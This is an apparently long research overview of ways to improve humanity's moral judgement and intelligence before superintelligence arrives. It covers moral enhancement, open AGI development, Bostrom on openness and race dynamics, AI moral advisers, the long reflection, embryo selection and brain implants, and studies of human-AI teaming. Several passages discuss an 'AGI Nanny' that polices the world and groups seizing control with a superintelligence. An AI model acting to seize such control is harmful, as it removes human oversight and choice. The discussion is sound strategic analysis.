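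Their reply is convincing for a treatment that makes people care more, but less so for what they called the God Machine, an imaginary computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents any decision to commit an atrocity. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, accepted that this machine would restrict freedom, but thought that preventing harm to victims justified the restriction. They also argued that effective moral enhancement depends on moral reasoning, so it could not replace reasoning as Harris feared. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that blocking someone's actions may leave their motives as bad as before. On the philosopher Thomas Douglas's definition, an intervention counts as moral enhancement only if one can reasonably expect it to give a person morally better motives, so the God Machine seems closer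 to policing.

Critics have often read Persson and Savulescu as wanting to delay cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready. Gordon and Ragonese objected in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022) that the delay would also hold back moral enhancement, which depends on scientific progress. Persson and Savulescu had already denied wanting a pause, and had given the same reason. They wanted to use faster research partly to find ways of improving people's motives. But other researchers would also work faster, and some would make discoveries that increase the danger. Unless people direct the extra effort towards moral enhancement, IA could shorten the time between the danger and the remedy without changing which comes first.

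### Learning ethics from early AI

Goertzel and Pitt most clearly expressed the hope that spreading weaker AI would give people moral understanding. They doubted that anyone could guarantee the behaviour of an AI much cleverer than its makers. Instead, they wanted developers to build early AGI systems in the open and revise ethical theory using what they learned at each stage.

They planned to begin with computer game characters run by OpenCog, their open-source AI project. Human players would act as teachers, rewarding good behaviour and explaining why they disapproved of bad behaviour. The AI would also watch how the teachers treated each other. If a teacher broke their own rules, the AI could ask why, and might discover an exception the teacher had never stated. Later systems could learn from many people at once through online worlds. Programmers, ethicists and ordinary users would therefore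 share the moral work, which would continue throughout the early stages of AGI.

Goertzel and Pitt preferred human discussion to CEV for questions on which people disagree. They based their approach on a method Adam Kahane had used to help opponents work out a peaceful end to apartheid in South Africa. People with conflicting views imagine several possible futures in detail, which builds trust and draws them away from abstract slogans. The aim is to combine their views into something new, which Goertzel and Pitt called a "coherent blended volition". The blend succeeds only if everyone agrees that it keeps enough of what is essential to them.

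If eight billion people met in groups of 20, and each group sent one delegate to another group of 20, a single group would remain after eight rounds, or two years at three months a round. The bigger obstacle might be that each blend leaves something out, so a person's deepest concern might survive the first meeting but disappear by the fourth. Delegates might also change their minds or bargain for themselves. Goertzel and Pitt hoped that better internet tools, and eventually AI moderators, would help with this, but admitted that building them in time would be hard.

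Their reasons for openness were partly practical. Outsiders can find mistakes in published software that its developers missed. Secret projects can fail too, since a member may defect or somebody may seize the project by force. They knew that terrorists could copy an open project, but noted that terrorist groups had made little use of the dangerous knowledge already available, apparently because few of their members had the skills to turn it into working technology. That was a reasonable observation in 2012, but the spread of AI weakens this protection if AI supplies the missing skills.

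The plan also depends on lessons from the early stages still applying later. Teaching a game character to share may show people a lot about how machines learn rules but very little about what a system will do once nobody can stop it. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, expected considerably less than 16 years between human-level AI and changes that would transform the world. On that forecast, most of the learning would have to happen before AI reached the human level. Despite expecting so little time, Goertzel objected to leaving advanced AI to a small elite.

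### What sharing does to a race

Goertzel and Pitt recognised that they had no rigorous way to weigh openness against secrecy. Five years later, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* distinguished the effects of publishing AI research and source code promptly. Openness could speed up AI development, narrow the gap between the leading developers, and let more outsiders take part.

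Faster AI development would leave less time for safety research, cognitive enhancement and better institutions, all of which might prepare people for AI. This counts against the claim that sharing AI gives people more time. But Bostrom thought the effect was fairly weak, because a little more openness would probably speed up development only modestly.

He was more worried about competition. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computers and data, so more of them stay near the front. Suppose the leader needs six months of extra work to make a finished system controllable. It can wait if it is a year ahead, but if it is only a month ahead, waiting would let a less careful developer finish first. The same problem arises if safety measures make an AI a hundred times slower. Adding competitors also makes it less likely that everyone waits. If each of three teams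 has an independent 80% chance of waiting until its system is safe, the chance that they all wait is 51%. With ten such teams it falls to 11%. Sharing could therefore help with condition 1, the wide spread of weaker AI and IA, but make condition 4 harder to meet, because more developers would have to accept any moral conclusion for it to be effective.

Openness also has advantages. Bostrom noted that outside critics may help safety more than capability, because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance, where weaknesses soon become obvious. Wider access makes it less likely that one small group will take all the benefits or impose its preferences on everyone else. If competitors expect to share the gains whoever wins, they have less reason to hurry.

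Much of the disagreement goes away once we specify what developers should be open about. Bostrom thought that sharing safety methods was clearly good if it didn't reveal too much else, and that openness about goals and governance was generally welcome. Ethicists trying to learn from an early AI mostly need to study its behaviour, training and mistakes, and they can do much of that without the right to copy it. Publishing the code of the most advanced systems is much riskier. Bostrom considered having developers publish code now and stop when it becomes dangerous, but then nobody could rely on them to share the benefits later.

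Goertzel and Pitt had also considered ways to slow AGI development. One possibility was an "AGI Nanny", an AI of at least human intelligence with the power to watch and police the whole world but no goal of radically improving itself. It would leave most science alone but forcibly prevent anyone from creating highly advanced AGI too soon. Once people understood AGI and its ethics well enough, the Nanny would give up control.

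The Nanny would satisfy condition 2 by force, since the interval would last as long as it kept control. But it would block radical enhancement of the human brain, so people would have to do their moral thinking with weak amplification at most. This restriction makes sense if strongly amplified people might start a takeoff themselves. It would be a mistake if Wei Dai is right that people need to become much cleverer before they can build a safe superintelligence.

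The Nanny's designers would also have to settle some moral questions before starting it, such as which research is too dangerous, how much surveillance is acceptable and what would show that people were ready. Goertzel and Pitt saw no reason in principle why it couldn't work, but asked how it could come to power ethically and what would happen if it behaved unexpectedly. A team building a Nanny might also have to rush its work to beat another team using the same open code to build a self-improving AI, even though the Nanny is meant to give everyone more time.

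### Moral advice for one person at a time

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Savulescu and Alberto Giubilini proposed a more modest use of AI, software that would help people act on their own moral principles. They took the idea partly from the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, who knows all the relevant facts and judges them impartially and consistently. No person can meet this standard, but a computer can gather more information than its user, and it doesn't get tired or angry. The user would still supply the principles and make the final decision.

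Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers thought this left the user with too little to do. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), they proposed an AI that would help people reason better by questioning them, as Socrates did in Plato's dialogues. It would ask them to define their terms, check their facts, look for contradictions and consider what they had overlooked. Lara and Deckers hoped that users would become better at moral reasoning even without the AI's help.

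Suppose Maya has promised £2,000 to a charity that distributes malaria nets, and her brother asks her for the money to cover overdue rent. She has told Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser that she cares about keeping promises and doing as much good as she can, but that family comes first in an emergency. The adviser finds that her brother needs only £1,200 to keep his flat, and that the charity could use that £1,200 just as well in three months. It recommends that she give her brother the £1,200 now, send the charity £800, and make up the difference later. It might also point out that she refused to help a cousin in a similar position last year, so either that refusal or her present plan conflicts with her principles.

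Lara and Deckers's assistant would begin by asking Maya what she means by an emergency, and whether losing a flat counts if her brother could stay with their parents. It would then ask whether she would say the same about a close friend, and whether her promise to the charity matters less because nobody there knows her. She might still decide to pay the £1,200, or she might conclude that she had been using "family first" as an excuse to avoid an awkward conversation, and change the principle. The result is less predictable than the first adviser's recommendation, and reaching it would take her an evening instead of a minute.

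The first design works well for people whose principles are sound and whose mistakes come from ignorance, haste or inconsistency. If Maya's principles were cruel, the same software could help her be cruel more consistently, unless its designers had limited the principles it would accept. The second design has a better chance of improving judgement, and so of meeting condition 3, but it assumes that people want to be challenged, and many would switch it off. Its designers also influence the result by choosing the questions, because an assistant that always asks about distant strangers will lead people to different conclusions from one that always asks about loyalty. Researchers began to test how AI advice affects moral judgements only after both papers appeared.

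Neither design needs a long interval, since a person can use an adviser as soon as someone builds it. But both designs improve individual judgement, which doesn't automatically produce agreement. People could each make their own principles more consistent and still disagree with one another. The designs also do nothing about condition 4 unless the people who control the most powerful AI use an adviser and listen to it.

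### The long reflection

To give humanity much more time, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill proposed a long reflection, a period in which humanity works out what it values before doing anything it can't undo. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) makes it the second of three stages. First, humanity reaches existential security, where the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. During the long reflection, people work out what kind of future would be best. Finally, they try to achieve it, perhaps by settling other star systems or changing human nature.

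People would do the moral work themselves, through research and public debate, though they could use AI or amplified intelligence to help. Most people could carry on with ordinary life in the meantime. Ord didn't think they would have to answer every moral question before moving on, as long as they were confident enough in the general direction before each irreversible step. MacAskill has allowed for a reflection lasting tens of thousands of years. The proposal assumes that people's moral views would improve with time and argument, and that nobody would make an irreversible choice on everyone's behalf before the rest were ready.

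That last assumption raises the problem of enforcement, because a single group that sent self-copying machines to other stars, or seized control with a superintelligence, could end the reflection for everyone. With a 0.1% chance of this each year, the reflection would have a 90% chance of lasting a century, but less than a one in 20,000 chance of lasting ten thousand years. For an even chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 14,000, and no treaty or government has come close to showing such reliability.

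Hanson argued in 2021 that the long reflection was a bad idea, largely because stopping everyone from making irreversible changes would require something like a world government. A government strong enough to do that could also suppress innovation and dissent, and might become the permanent mistake that the reflection was meant to prevent. Supporters could reply that enforcement would only need to cover a few actions, such as launching interstellar probes or building an uncontrolled superintelligence. But the list would probably grow, because someone would soon argue that new religions, genetic changes in children or the creation of digital minds could also shape the future permanently.

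How the reflection would end is also unclear. Philosophers have argued about some questions for more than two thousand years without settling them. If humanity waited for unanimity, one stubborn group could delay everyone else forever. If it needed only 90% agreement, people would have a strong incentive to win by controlling schools and the media, or by having more children. The authorities who decided when the reflection was over would also lose much of their power when it ended, so they might keep finding reasons to continue. Ord's willingness to proceed step by step helps, because people could approve a reversible project while disagreeing about the final goal, though they would have to agree on which projects were reversible.

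Even a reflection of a few decades would not fit into a fast takeoff. Because Ord puts existential security first, humanity would need either to hold back superintelligence throughout the reflection or to have already built a safe one that would protect the process. In the second case, the developers would need a moral specification at the start, though a much smaller one than a complete theory of ethics. It would have to prevent anyone, including the developers, from seizing power and keep the important choices open. It would also have to settle some urgent questions, such as how to treat animals and any conscious AIs during the reflection, because the eventual conclusion would not help those who had suffered while others deliberated.

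## 2014 to 2026: how far biology and brain implants can raise intelligence, and how soon

Whichever procedure people choose for settling moral questions, they would probably use it better if they could think better. TsviBT's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* usefully surveys the ways biology and engineering might help. TsviBT wants to create many people seven standard deviations above average in intelligence, which on a bell curve is about one person in a trillion. TsviBT says the numbers in the overview's summary table are made up, so they are only one advocate's guesses about which methods are most promising.

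TsviBT thinks the method that will work is changing the genes a child starts with. Clinics already offer a mild version, in which parents choose among embryos and nobody alters any DNA.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection adds a few steps to ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF):

1. A doctor gives the woman hormones so that several eggs ripen at once, then collects them, and an embryologist fertilises them.
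2. About five days later, the embryologist takes a few cells from each embryo that is still growing, and freezes the embryos.
3. A laboratory reads the DNA in those cells at many places where people commonly differ.
4. A company adds up the small effects of these variants to give each embryo a polygenic score. It has estimated the effects from studies of the DNA and test results of very large numbers of adults.
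5. The parents choose an embryo and the clinic transfers it to the womb. If no pregnancy follows, they try the next one.

The parents could have had any of these children anyway, so the gain is the difference between the embryo they pick and the average of the batch. In IQ points, the expected gain is:

gain = (expected best of n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

R² is the share of the variance in IQ between people that the score predicts. IQs have a standard deviation of 15, so the predicted IQs of unrelated people have a standard deviation of 15 × √R². Siblings have half the genetic variance of unrelated people, so the formula divides R² by 2. The expected best of n is how far above the average the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies on average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

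Suppose a couple has ten embryos and R² is 0.10. The embryos' predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.05, or 3.35 points. The embryo with the highest predicted IQ should be about 1.54 × 3.35 = 5.2 points above the average of the batch.

This assumes that the score works as well between siblings as between strangers, that all ten embryos are healthy, and that the top-ranked one becomes the child. It also assumes that the parents don't resemble each other much in the relevant genes, that their ancestry is similar to that of the people in the original studies, and that they select only for IQ. Real couples usually do worse. If a couple has five embryos and each transfer has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, they will often have their second or third choice, and the expected gain falls to about 2.2 points. Parents who give equal weight to intelligence and to some unrelated aspect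 of health get about 71% of the gain in each.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published much larger figures in 2014. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) had announced their study of whether embryo selection would be a curiosity or a game-changer. The table compares their results with the formula's.

| Embryos | Gain if R² is 0.10 | Gain if R² is 0.20 | Shulman and Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
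| 10 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.9 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the embryos' predicted IQs would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The formula gives that figure only if R² is 0.5, meaning that the score predicts half of the variation in IQ between people. No score came close in 2014, and none does now. Shulman and Bostrom were estimating the most that selection could achieve once geneticists knew nearly everything about how common variants affect intelligence. In every column, going from ten embryos to a hundred raises the gain by only about 63%.

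### What a small gain does to a population

Five points make little difference to one child, but if everyone gained them, there would be many more exceptional people. If the average rose by 5 points and the spread stayed the same, 145 would be 2.67 standard deviations above the average instead of 3. About 1 person in 260 would score above 145 instead of 1 in 740, nearly three times as many. The share above 160 would nearly quadruple.

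However, IVF accounts for only about one birth in forty in the United States. If all those children gained 5 IQ points and nobody else did, the number of people above 145 in that generation would rise by less than 5%. Condition 1, the wide spread of weaker AI and IA, would therefore require many more people to use IVF, but the hormone injections and surgery deter most people who can conceive without them.

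Public opinion may be less of an obstacle. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. But these choices were hypothetical, and real patients have other priorities. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly of the screening company Herasight discusses why most parents don't simply pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

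### The evidence from siblings

Genetic predictions are useful for choosing between embryos only if they hold between siblings. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early genetic studies confused the direct effects of genes with the advantages of growing up in a well-off family. Suppose a variant has no effect on the brain but is more common in rich families, whose children go to better schools. It will predict test results among unrelated people, but it won't help parents choose between two embryos that would grow up in the same home and go to the same school.

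Researchers can check for this by seeing whether the sibling with the higher genetic score also does better on tests. Herasight did so in *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, using UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers. Among unrelated people, those with a genetic score one standard deviation higher did 0.406 standard deviations better on a reasoning test, on average (an R² of 16.4%). Among 4,642 pairs of siblings, the difference was 0.355 standard deviations, about 88% as large. For a couple choosing among ten embryos, that implies a gain of about 5.8 IQ points.

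The test has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so luck affects the results a lot. Herasight's researchers corrected for this and combined the result with data from American children, which raised the figure from 0.355 to 0.448. That corresponds to an R² of 0.20 and a gain of 7.3 points. The correction is reasonable, because genes affect a person's ability and not their luck, but the gain now depends on an estimate of how unreliable the test is.

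Nucleus Genomics, a rival company, reached almost the same result. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company's model explains about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability among family members. The company's figure of 14.3 points for ten embryos is the difference between the lowest-scoring embryo and the highest. The best embryo's expected advantage over an average one is half of that, about 7.2 points, which is close to what the formula gives for an R² of 0.19.

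Sasha Gusev, a geneticist critical of embryo screening, reached a slightly lower figure in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. He used a sibling study which suggested that common variants account for at most 14% of the differences in IQ. He then simulated 100,000 families that each chose the best of ten embryos, and they gained about 6 points. Gusev notes that when one person takes an IQ test twice within a month, the two results differ by an average of 8 points. He also thinks that ten healthy embryos is optimistic. Herasight's uncorrected result is just below his ceiling and its corrected result is above it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to treat noise in the test.

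A larger disagreement is over how much of the scores' predictive power remains when siblings are compared. Lin (2026), *What do polygenic scores really predict?*, found that among British twins followed from age 7 to 26, differences between families accounted for, on average, about half of what the scores predicted about cognitive ability and education. If Herasight's score also lost half of its strength between siblings, choosing among ten embryos would yield only about 3.3 points. The results probably differ in part because Herasight left data on years of schooling out of its score, since schooling depends heavily on the family. But Herasight sells the test, and the journal that published its study let it keep the score's exact recipe secret, although one of the three reviewers wanted the paper rejected if the recipe was missing. A test by independent researchers on new siblings would be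 more convincing.

Together, these results suggest an average gain of perhaps 3 to 7 IQ points from ten embryos, and less from the smaller number that most couples have. The gain for a particular family is much less certain. Siblings' IQs typically correlate at about 0.5, so the higher-scoring of two embryos would become the more intelligent adult about 65% of the time with an R² of 0.20 and about 60% of the time with an R² of 0.10, compared with 50% by chance.

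Regulators and doctors have objected mainly to the way companies sell such uncertain predictions. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, found that Nucleus had overstated its accuracy for IQ, height, eye colour and the risk of disease. Nucleus said it would appeal (The Biotech Times, *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims*, 2026). ESHRE, the European society for reproductive medicine, calls predictions for individuals "highly unreliable". Its American counterpart, ASRM (2025), concluded that clinics should not offer polygenic screening for now, even for disease. A separate opinion from its ethics committee, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), rules out selection for non-medical traits. In December 2026, CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing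 says it helps parents* reported that Nucleus was still offering predictions of intelligence.

Nobody has yet measured the result in the children. Nucleus launched its embryo service in June 2025, so the oldest children whose parents used it are still babies. Gusev also worries about side effects, because researchers don't fully understand what the scores measure. In several studies, the same variants seemed to raise a trait when the child had them and to lower it when the parents did, which he takes as a sign of hidden errors in the data. Herasight compared its score with 20 psychological traits in American 9- and 10-year-olds, and found that children with higher scores had slightly fewer behavioural problems and no more autistic traits. This is reassuring, but the study could not detect problems that begin in adulthood.

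### More eggs and more rounds

Anomaly hopes to overcome the shortage of embryos by growing eggs from other cells, a technique called in vitro gametogenesis. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*, he describes it as a priority for the next stage of reproductive genetics. With a hundred embryos and an R² of 0.20, the expected gain rises from 7.3 to 11.9 points. The technique would also spare women the hormones and surgery, and that might do more than the extra points to make embryo selection common.

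In 2016 Japanese researchers bred healthy mice from eggs grown from skin cells. Making human eggs has been much harder. In 2025 a team in Oregon replaced the nuclei of donated eggs with nuclei from human skin cells, and prompted the eggs to discard half of their chromosomes, as an egg normally does. They fertilised 82 of these eggs. Only about 9% reached the stage at which clinics usually transfer embryos, and those had abnormal chromosomes.

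Reliable laboratory eggs and sperm would also allow repeated selection without waiting for anyone to grow up. *Iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with first describing the idea in 2009. Researchers would choose the best embryos from a batch, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make a new batch, and repeat. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten, at 7.3 points a round, would add about 36 points, which counts as strong amplification. The real total would be lower, because each round leaves less variation to select from. Shulman and Bostrom, with their more generous assumption, put the limit for five rounds at 65 points.

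TsviBT prefers related methods that select individual chromosomes, or that repeatedly choose among cells as they divide to form eggs or sperm. TsviBT estimates that these could produce a genome scoring ten standard deviations above average. Existing scores explain more than 12% of the differences in IQ, so each standard deviation of score corresponds to at least a third of a standard deviation of IQ, and ten would add about 50 points. If the necessary cell biology worked, the process might cost very roughly $100,000 and take a few months.

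The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has ever had a score near that high. The effects of the variants may not keep adding up so far outside the range in which researchers measured them. Chicken breeding gives reason for both hope and caution. Between 1957 and 2005, breeders roughly quadrupled the weight of meat chickens at a given age, far beyond anything in the original flock, but heavy, fast-growing birds are prone to lameness and heart failure.

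TsviBT thinks the main obstacle is the epigenome, the set of chemical marks that control which genes are active in a cell. Eggs and sperm carry particular patterns of these marks, and an embryo needs them to develop normally. Researchers can't yet reliably recreate the patterns in cells they have grown and selected in the laboratory. A mistake would harm a child, so they would need a lot of evidence from animals before trying this in humans.

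### Editing embryos

Gene editing could in principle give an embryo variants that neither parent has. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies from edited embryos, twin girls whose genes he had tried to alter to protect them from HIV. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. His tool cuts both strands of the DNA, and the repair can go wrong. In 2026 a team at Columbia University instead used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA, on human embryos. Moran reports in *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome* that this avoided the chromosome damage the older method causes. Gefen (2026) explains in *Scientists edited DNA in human embryos* that the team never intended to start a pregnancy.

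Making babies from gene-edited embryos is still illegal in the United States and many other countries. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) describes a visit to Origin Genomics, a New York startup that hopes to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. If it succeeds and the law changes, doctors would probably begin with serious diseases caused by a single faulty gene.

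Intelligence is a much harder target, because thousands of variants affect it and nearly all of them have tiny effects. A gain of 30 points might require hundreds of changes in one embryo without a serious mistake. Anomaly told SynBioBeta that editing many places at once "may be quite a few years away". Editing also requires more knowledge than selection does. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so a variant can predict intelligence merely because it sits next to the one that affects the brain. Parents who select an embryo get the whole stretch and needn't know which variant matters, but an edit raises intelligence only if it changes the variant that affects the brain.

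### The twenty-year wait

Any method used before birth takes about two decades to produce an adult researcher. A child conceived with a new method in January 2027 would be born that autumn, turn 20 in 2047, and probably finish a doctorate in the early 2050s. Very able people sometimes do important work in their late teens, but a new field needs more than a few prodigies. If the method takes ten years to develop, all these dates will be ten years later.

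The delay also makes the method slow to improve. Researchers could get a useful first result by testing the children at about age 8, but they would have to wait much longer to learn about the children's adult abilities, mental health and judgement. TsviBT thinks there is probably still time for this, but that depends on when AGI arrives, or whether people delay it.

### Drugs and gene editing for adults

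A method that worked on adults would avoid the wait, and its users could consent. So far, no method for adults has produced a large gain.

Stimulants are the most widely used, though TsviBT dismisses this whole family of drugs as "weaksauce". Roberts and colleagues pooled trials in healthy adults in 2020 and found that modafinil improved performance by about 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by about 0.21. If those gains carried over fully to IQ, they would be worth two or three points, and only while the drug lasted. The drugs may help even less with difficult problems. In 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people stimulants or a placebo and asked them to pack a knapsack with the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. People worked harder on the drugs but found worse solutions.

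TsviBT is more interested in finding the signals that let children learn quickly and switching them on again in adults, but hasn't looked into the idea enough to know whether it makes sense. The brain may have permanently removed some of the necessary connections by the end of childhood.

Editing genes in an adult's brain cells looks more powerful in theory. TsviBT's optimistic upper estimate is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. An adult would gain much less than an embryo from the same edits, because many of the relevant genes have already had their effect, the edits would miss many cells, and the editing tools can damage DNA. The most immediate problem is delivering the editing tools to the brain. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a base editor designed for his own mutation, but they had to change only one DNA letter, in the liver, which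 easily takes up particles from the blood. The brain has a barrier that keeps most such particles out.

Surgeons might also transplant neurons. TsviBT suggests more than 100 million, about 0.1% of the number in a human brain. Doctors have tried smaller transplants to treat brain damage and Parkinson's disease. But nobody knows how to grow neurons of high enough quality, or whether extra ones would contribute to an adult's thinking. The main limit on thinking may be communication between distant parts of the brain, in which case more neurons wouldn't help much.

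### Brain implants

Implants have improved greatly as medical devices. People with paralysis can use them to move a cursor, control a robotic arm or type. In a trial published in 2024, a man who had lost clear speech to motor neurone disease could hold conversations again, using 256 electrodes and a computer that identified about 97% of his words correctly. In 2018, researchers reported that epilepsy patients did about a third better on memory tests when electrodes replayed patterns of activity from the hippocampus.

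In each case the implant restored something illness had taken away, or helped a brain that already had a disorder. No trial has shown that an implant raises a healthy person's intelligence, and hardly any have tested this, since few doctors would open the skull of someone who is well. A faster link to a computer might not help much either. TsviBT argues that programmers don't know what a computer should do to a brain's signals to improve its thinking.

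TsviBT therefore prefers to link brain tissue to other brain tissue, because neurons can already use each other's signals. About half of the human brain is long fibres that carry signals between regions, compared with about a tenth of a rodent's. Electrodes in several regions, joined by wires, could add more of these connections. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and TsviBT guesses that a large effect would need more than a million. Going from 10,000 to a million takes between six and seven doublings. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had been doubling about every seven years. At that pace the increase would take more than 45 years, but if companies managed a doubling every two years, it would take about 13.

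Electrodes would also have to do less damage. According to TsviBT, current ones kill more neurons than they record, which is acceptable for someone with paralysis but not for a healthy person who wants a million of them. Linking two people's brains might need about a hundred times fewer connections, so researchers could try it sooner. But they would still be separate people, and TsviBT isn't sure they would be much better at philosophy than two people who talk.

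### Emulating brains

Progress towards whole brain emulation has come mainly from mapping. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986. In 2024 an international team published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Another group built a simple computer model from the map. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a real fly extend its mouthparts to feed. In 2025 a third project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing about 500 million connections.

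These results are impressive, but a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and a map of connections isn't enough to reproduce a working mind. The fly model reproduces some quick responses, but it doesn't learn, and it leaves out most of the chemistry that changes a fly's behaviour over minutes and hours. TsviBT regards these slower changes as the central unsolved problem. Scientists understand a good deal about what neurons do in less than a second but much less about what they do over more than five seconds, and thinking about anything difficult takes longer than that. Biologists have known the roundworm's wiring for forty years, and there is still no emulation that behaves like the animal in every respect.

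TsviBT also considers emulation the method most likely to distort a person's values. The deep brain structures that do most to shape what people care about are more varied than the cortex, so they would take more work to model accurately. Engineers under pressure would probably fill the gaps with whatever made the emulation perform well on tasks. The resulting copy could reason like the original but care about different things, which would defeat the purpose for anyone hoping for better moral judgement. A partial success could also help somebody build AGI, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom had already warned.

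### Why aim for large gains

TsviBT argues against pursuing small gains first, despite the many obstacles to large ones, partly because small gains do little to increase the number of people at the very top. TsviBT's hypothetical gain of half a standard deviation for a tenth of the population would raise the number of people with an IQ above 160 only about 1.6 times. Even if everyone received that gain, the number would rise only about sevenfold. A gain of three standard deviations for a hundredth of the population would raise it about 50 times, and about one person in 8,000 would need this larger gain to produce the same 1.6-fold increase.

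TsviBT also doubts that weak methods are much easier to develop than strong ones. Most weak methods improve alertness or focus instead of general intelligence, and their effects don't add up, because someone who has already had enough coffee gains nothing from a second stimulant. Small effects are also hard to measure when practice alone improves people's test results. Embryo selection is the exception, but TsviBT thinks the evidence that selecting embryos by polygenic score can raise a child's IQ by a few points is also evidence that using the same score more intensively could raise it by many. Researchers who can show that a method improves general intelligence have probably solved the hardest part of making it strong.

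This argument assumes that intelligence has increasing returns, so that going from an IQ of 130 to 160 does more for the world than going from 100 to 130. TsviBT admits that this needs a citation. The assumption is plausible for problems that only a few people can solve, but less so for problems that need many people to cooperate. Counting only people above 160 also leaves out what weak amplification might do for voters, officials and ordinary researchers, whom condition 1 is mainly about.

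Larger changes are also riskier. Parents who choose the best of ten embryos get a child they could have had by chance, but a child with a score ten standard deviations above average would be unlike anyone who has ever lived, and couldn't consent to the experiment. TsviBT suggests that the same technology could make such children unusually healthy and sane, but recommends going no further than seven standard deviations because of the risks.

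TsviBT accepts that adult methods, though less certain to work, have one advantage. If one of them produced a small gain next year, the scientists working on stronger methods could use it on themselves the year after, whereas children born from embryos selected today couldn't join that work until the late 2040s.

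## 2022 to 2026: what widely used AI has done to people's reasoning and moral judgement

While biologists worked on stronger methods, AI became the intelligence amplifier most people have. More than a billion people now use it. Gallup found in August 2026 that 53% of American employees used it at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily.

That largely meets the part of condition 1 that concerns weaker AI. It is not evidence for or against condition 3, that the tools improve people's moral judgement as well as their power to get what they want. Researchers have run many relevant experiments since 2022, though often with models that are now out of date.

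Some people in AI safety had hoped to design an intelligence amplifier deliberately. In 2023 janus, a pseudonymous researcher, and Nicholas Kees proposed "cyborgism", which *The Compleat Cybornaut* describes as using the increasingly general intelligence of language models while people stay in control. A model trained only to predict text can continue a passage in many ways, so a researcher using this method asks for several continuations of their notes, keeps the most promising one, edits it and asks for more. Unlike in Ashby's amplifier, a person makes each selection.

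The proposers thought that turning language models into autonomous agents was dangerous and wasted what the models were best at. They hoped that cyborgs would speed up alignment research more than AI research in general, but admitted that the opposite could happen. Readers doubted that the person would stay in control. Someone who spends all day choosing among a model's suggestions is limited to those suggestions, and may gradually come to think along the same lines. The main evidence that the method worked was janus's personal account of using it. AI companies have since put most of their effort into agents that work alone.

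### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without it, which is augmentation. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, so there was no synergy. The same pattern appeared in chess, where the computer still improved its human partner's results long after the partner had stopped improving the computer's results.

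Two of the tasks they discuss show why. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone, compared with 73% for the AI and 90% for the two together. The researchers think people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times.

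Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it, so the average person with AI would beat about 70% of those working alone. They still did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

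The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI on its own. The agents may also have made mistakes, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. But almost none of the papers in this analysis were in the earlier one, and the two analyses agree closely.

Condition 3 doesn't strictly require synergy, because AI can improve people's moral decisions even when the AI alone would have decided better. But a lack of synergy gives people a reason to hand the decision over. A hospital that finds its doctors make the AI's diagnoses worse has a good argument for leaving the doctors out. Someone could make the same argument about judges or legislators, though it would be much harder to check.

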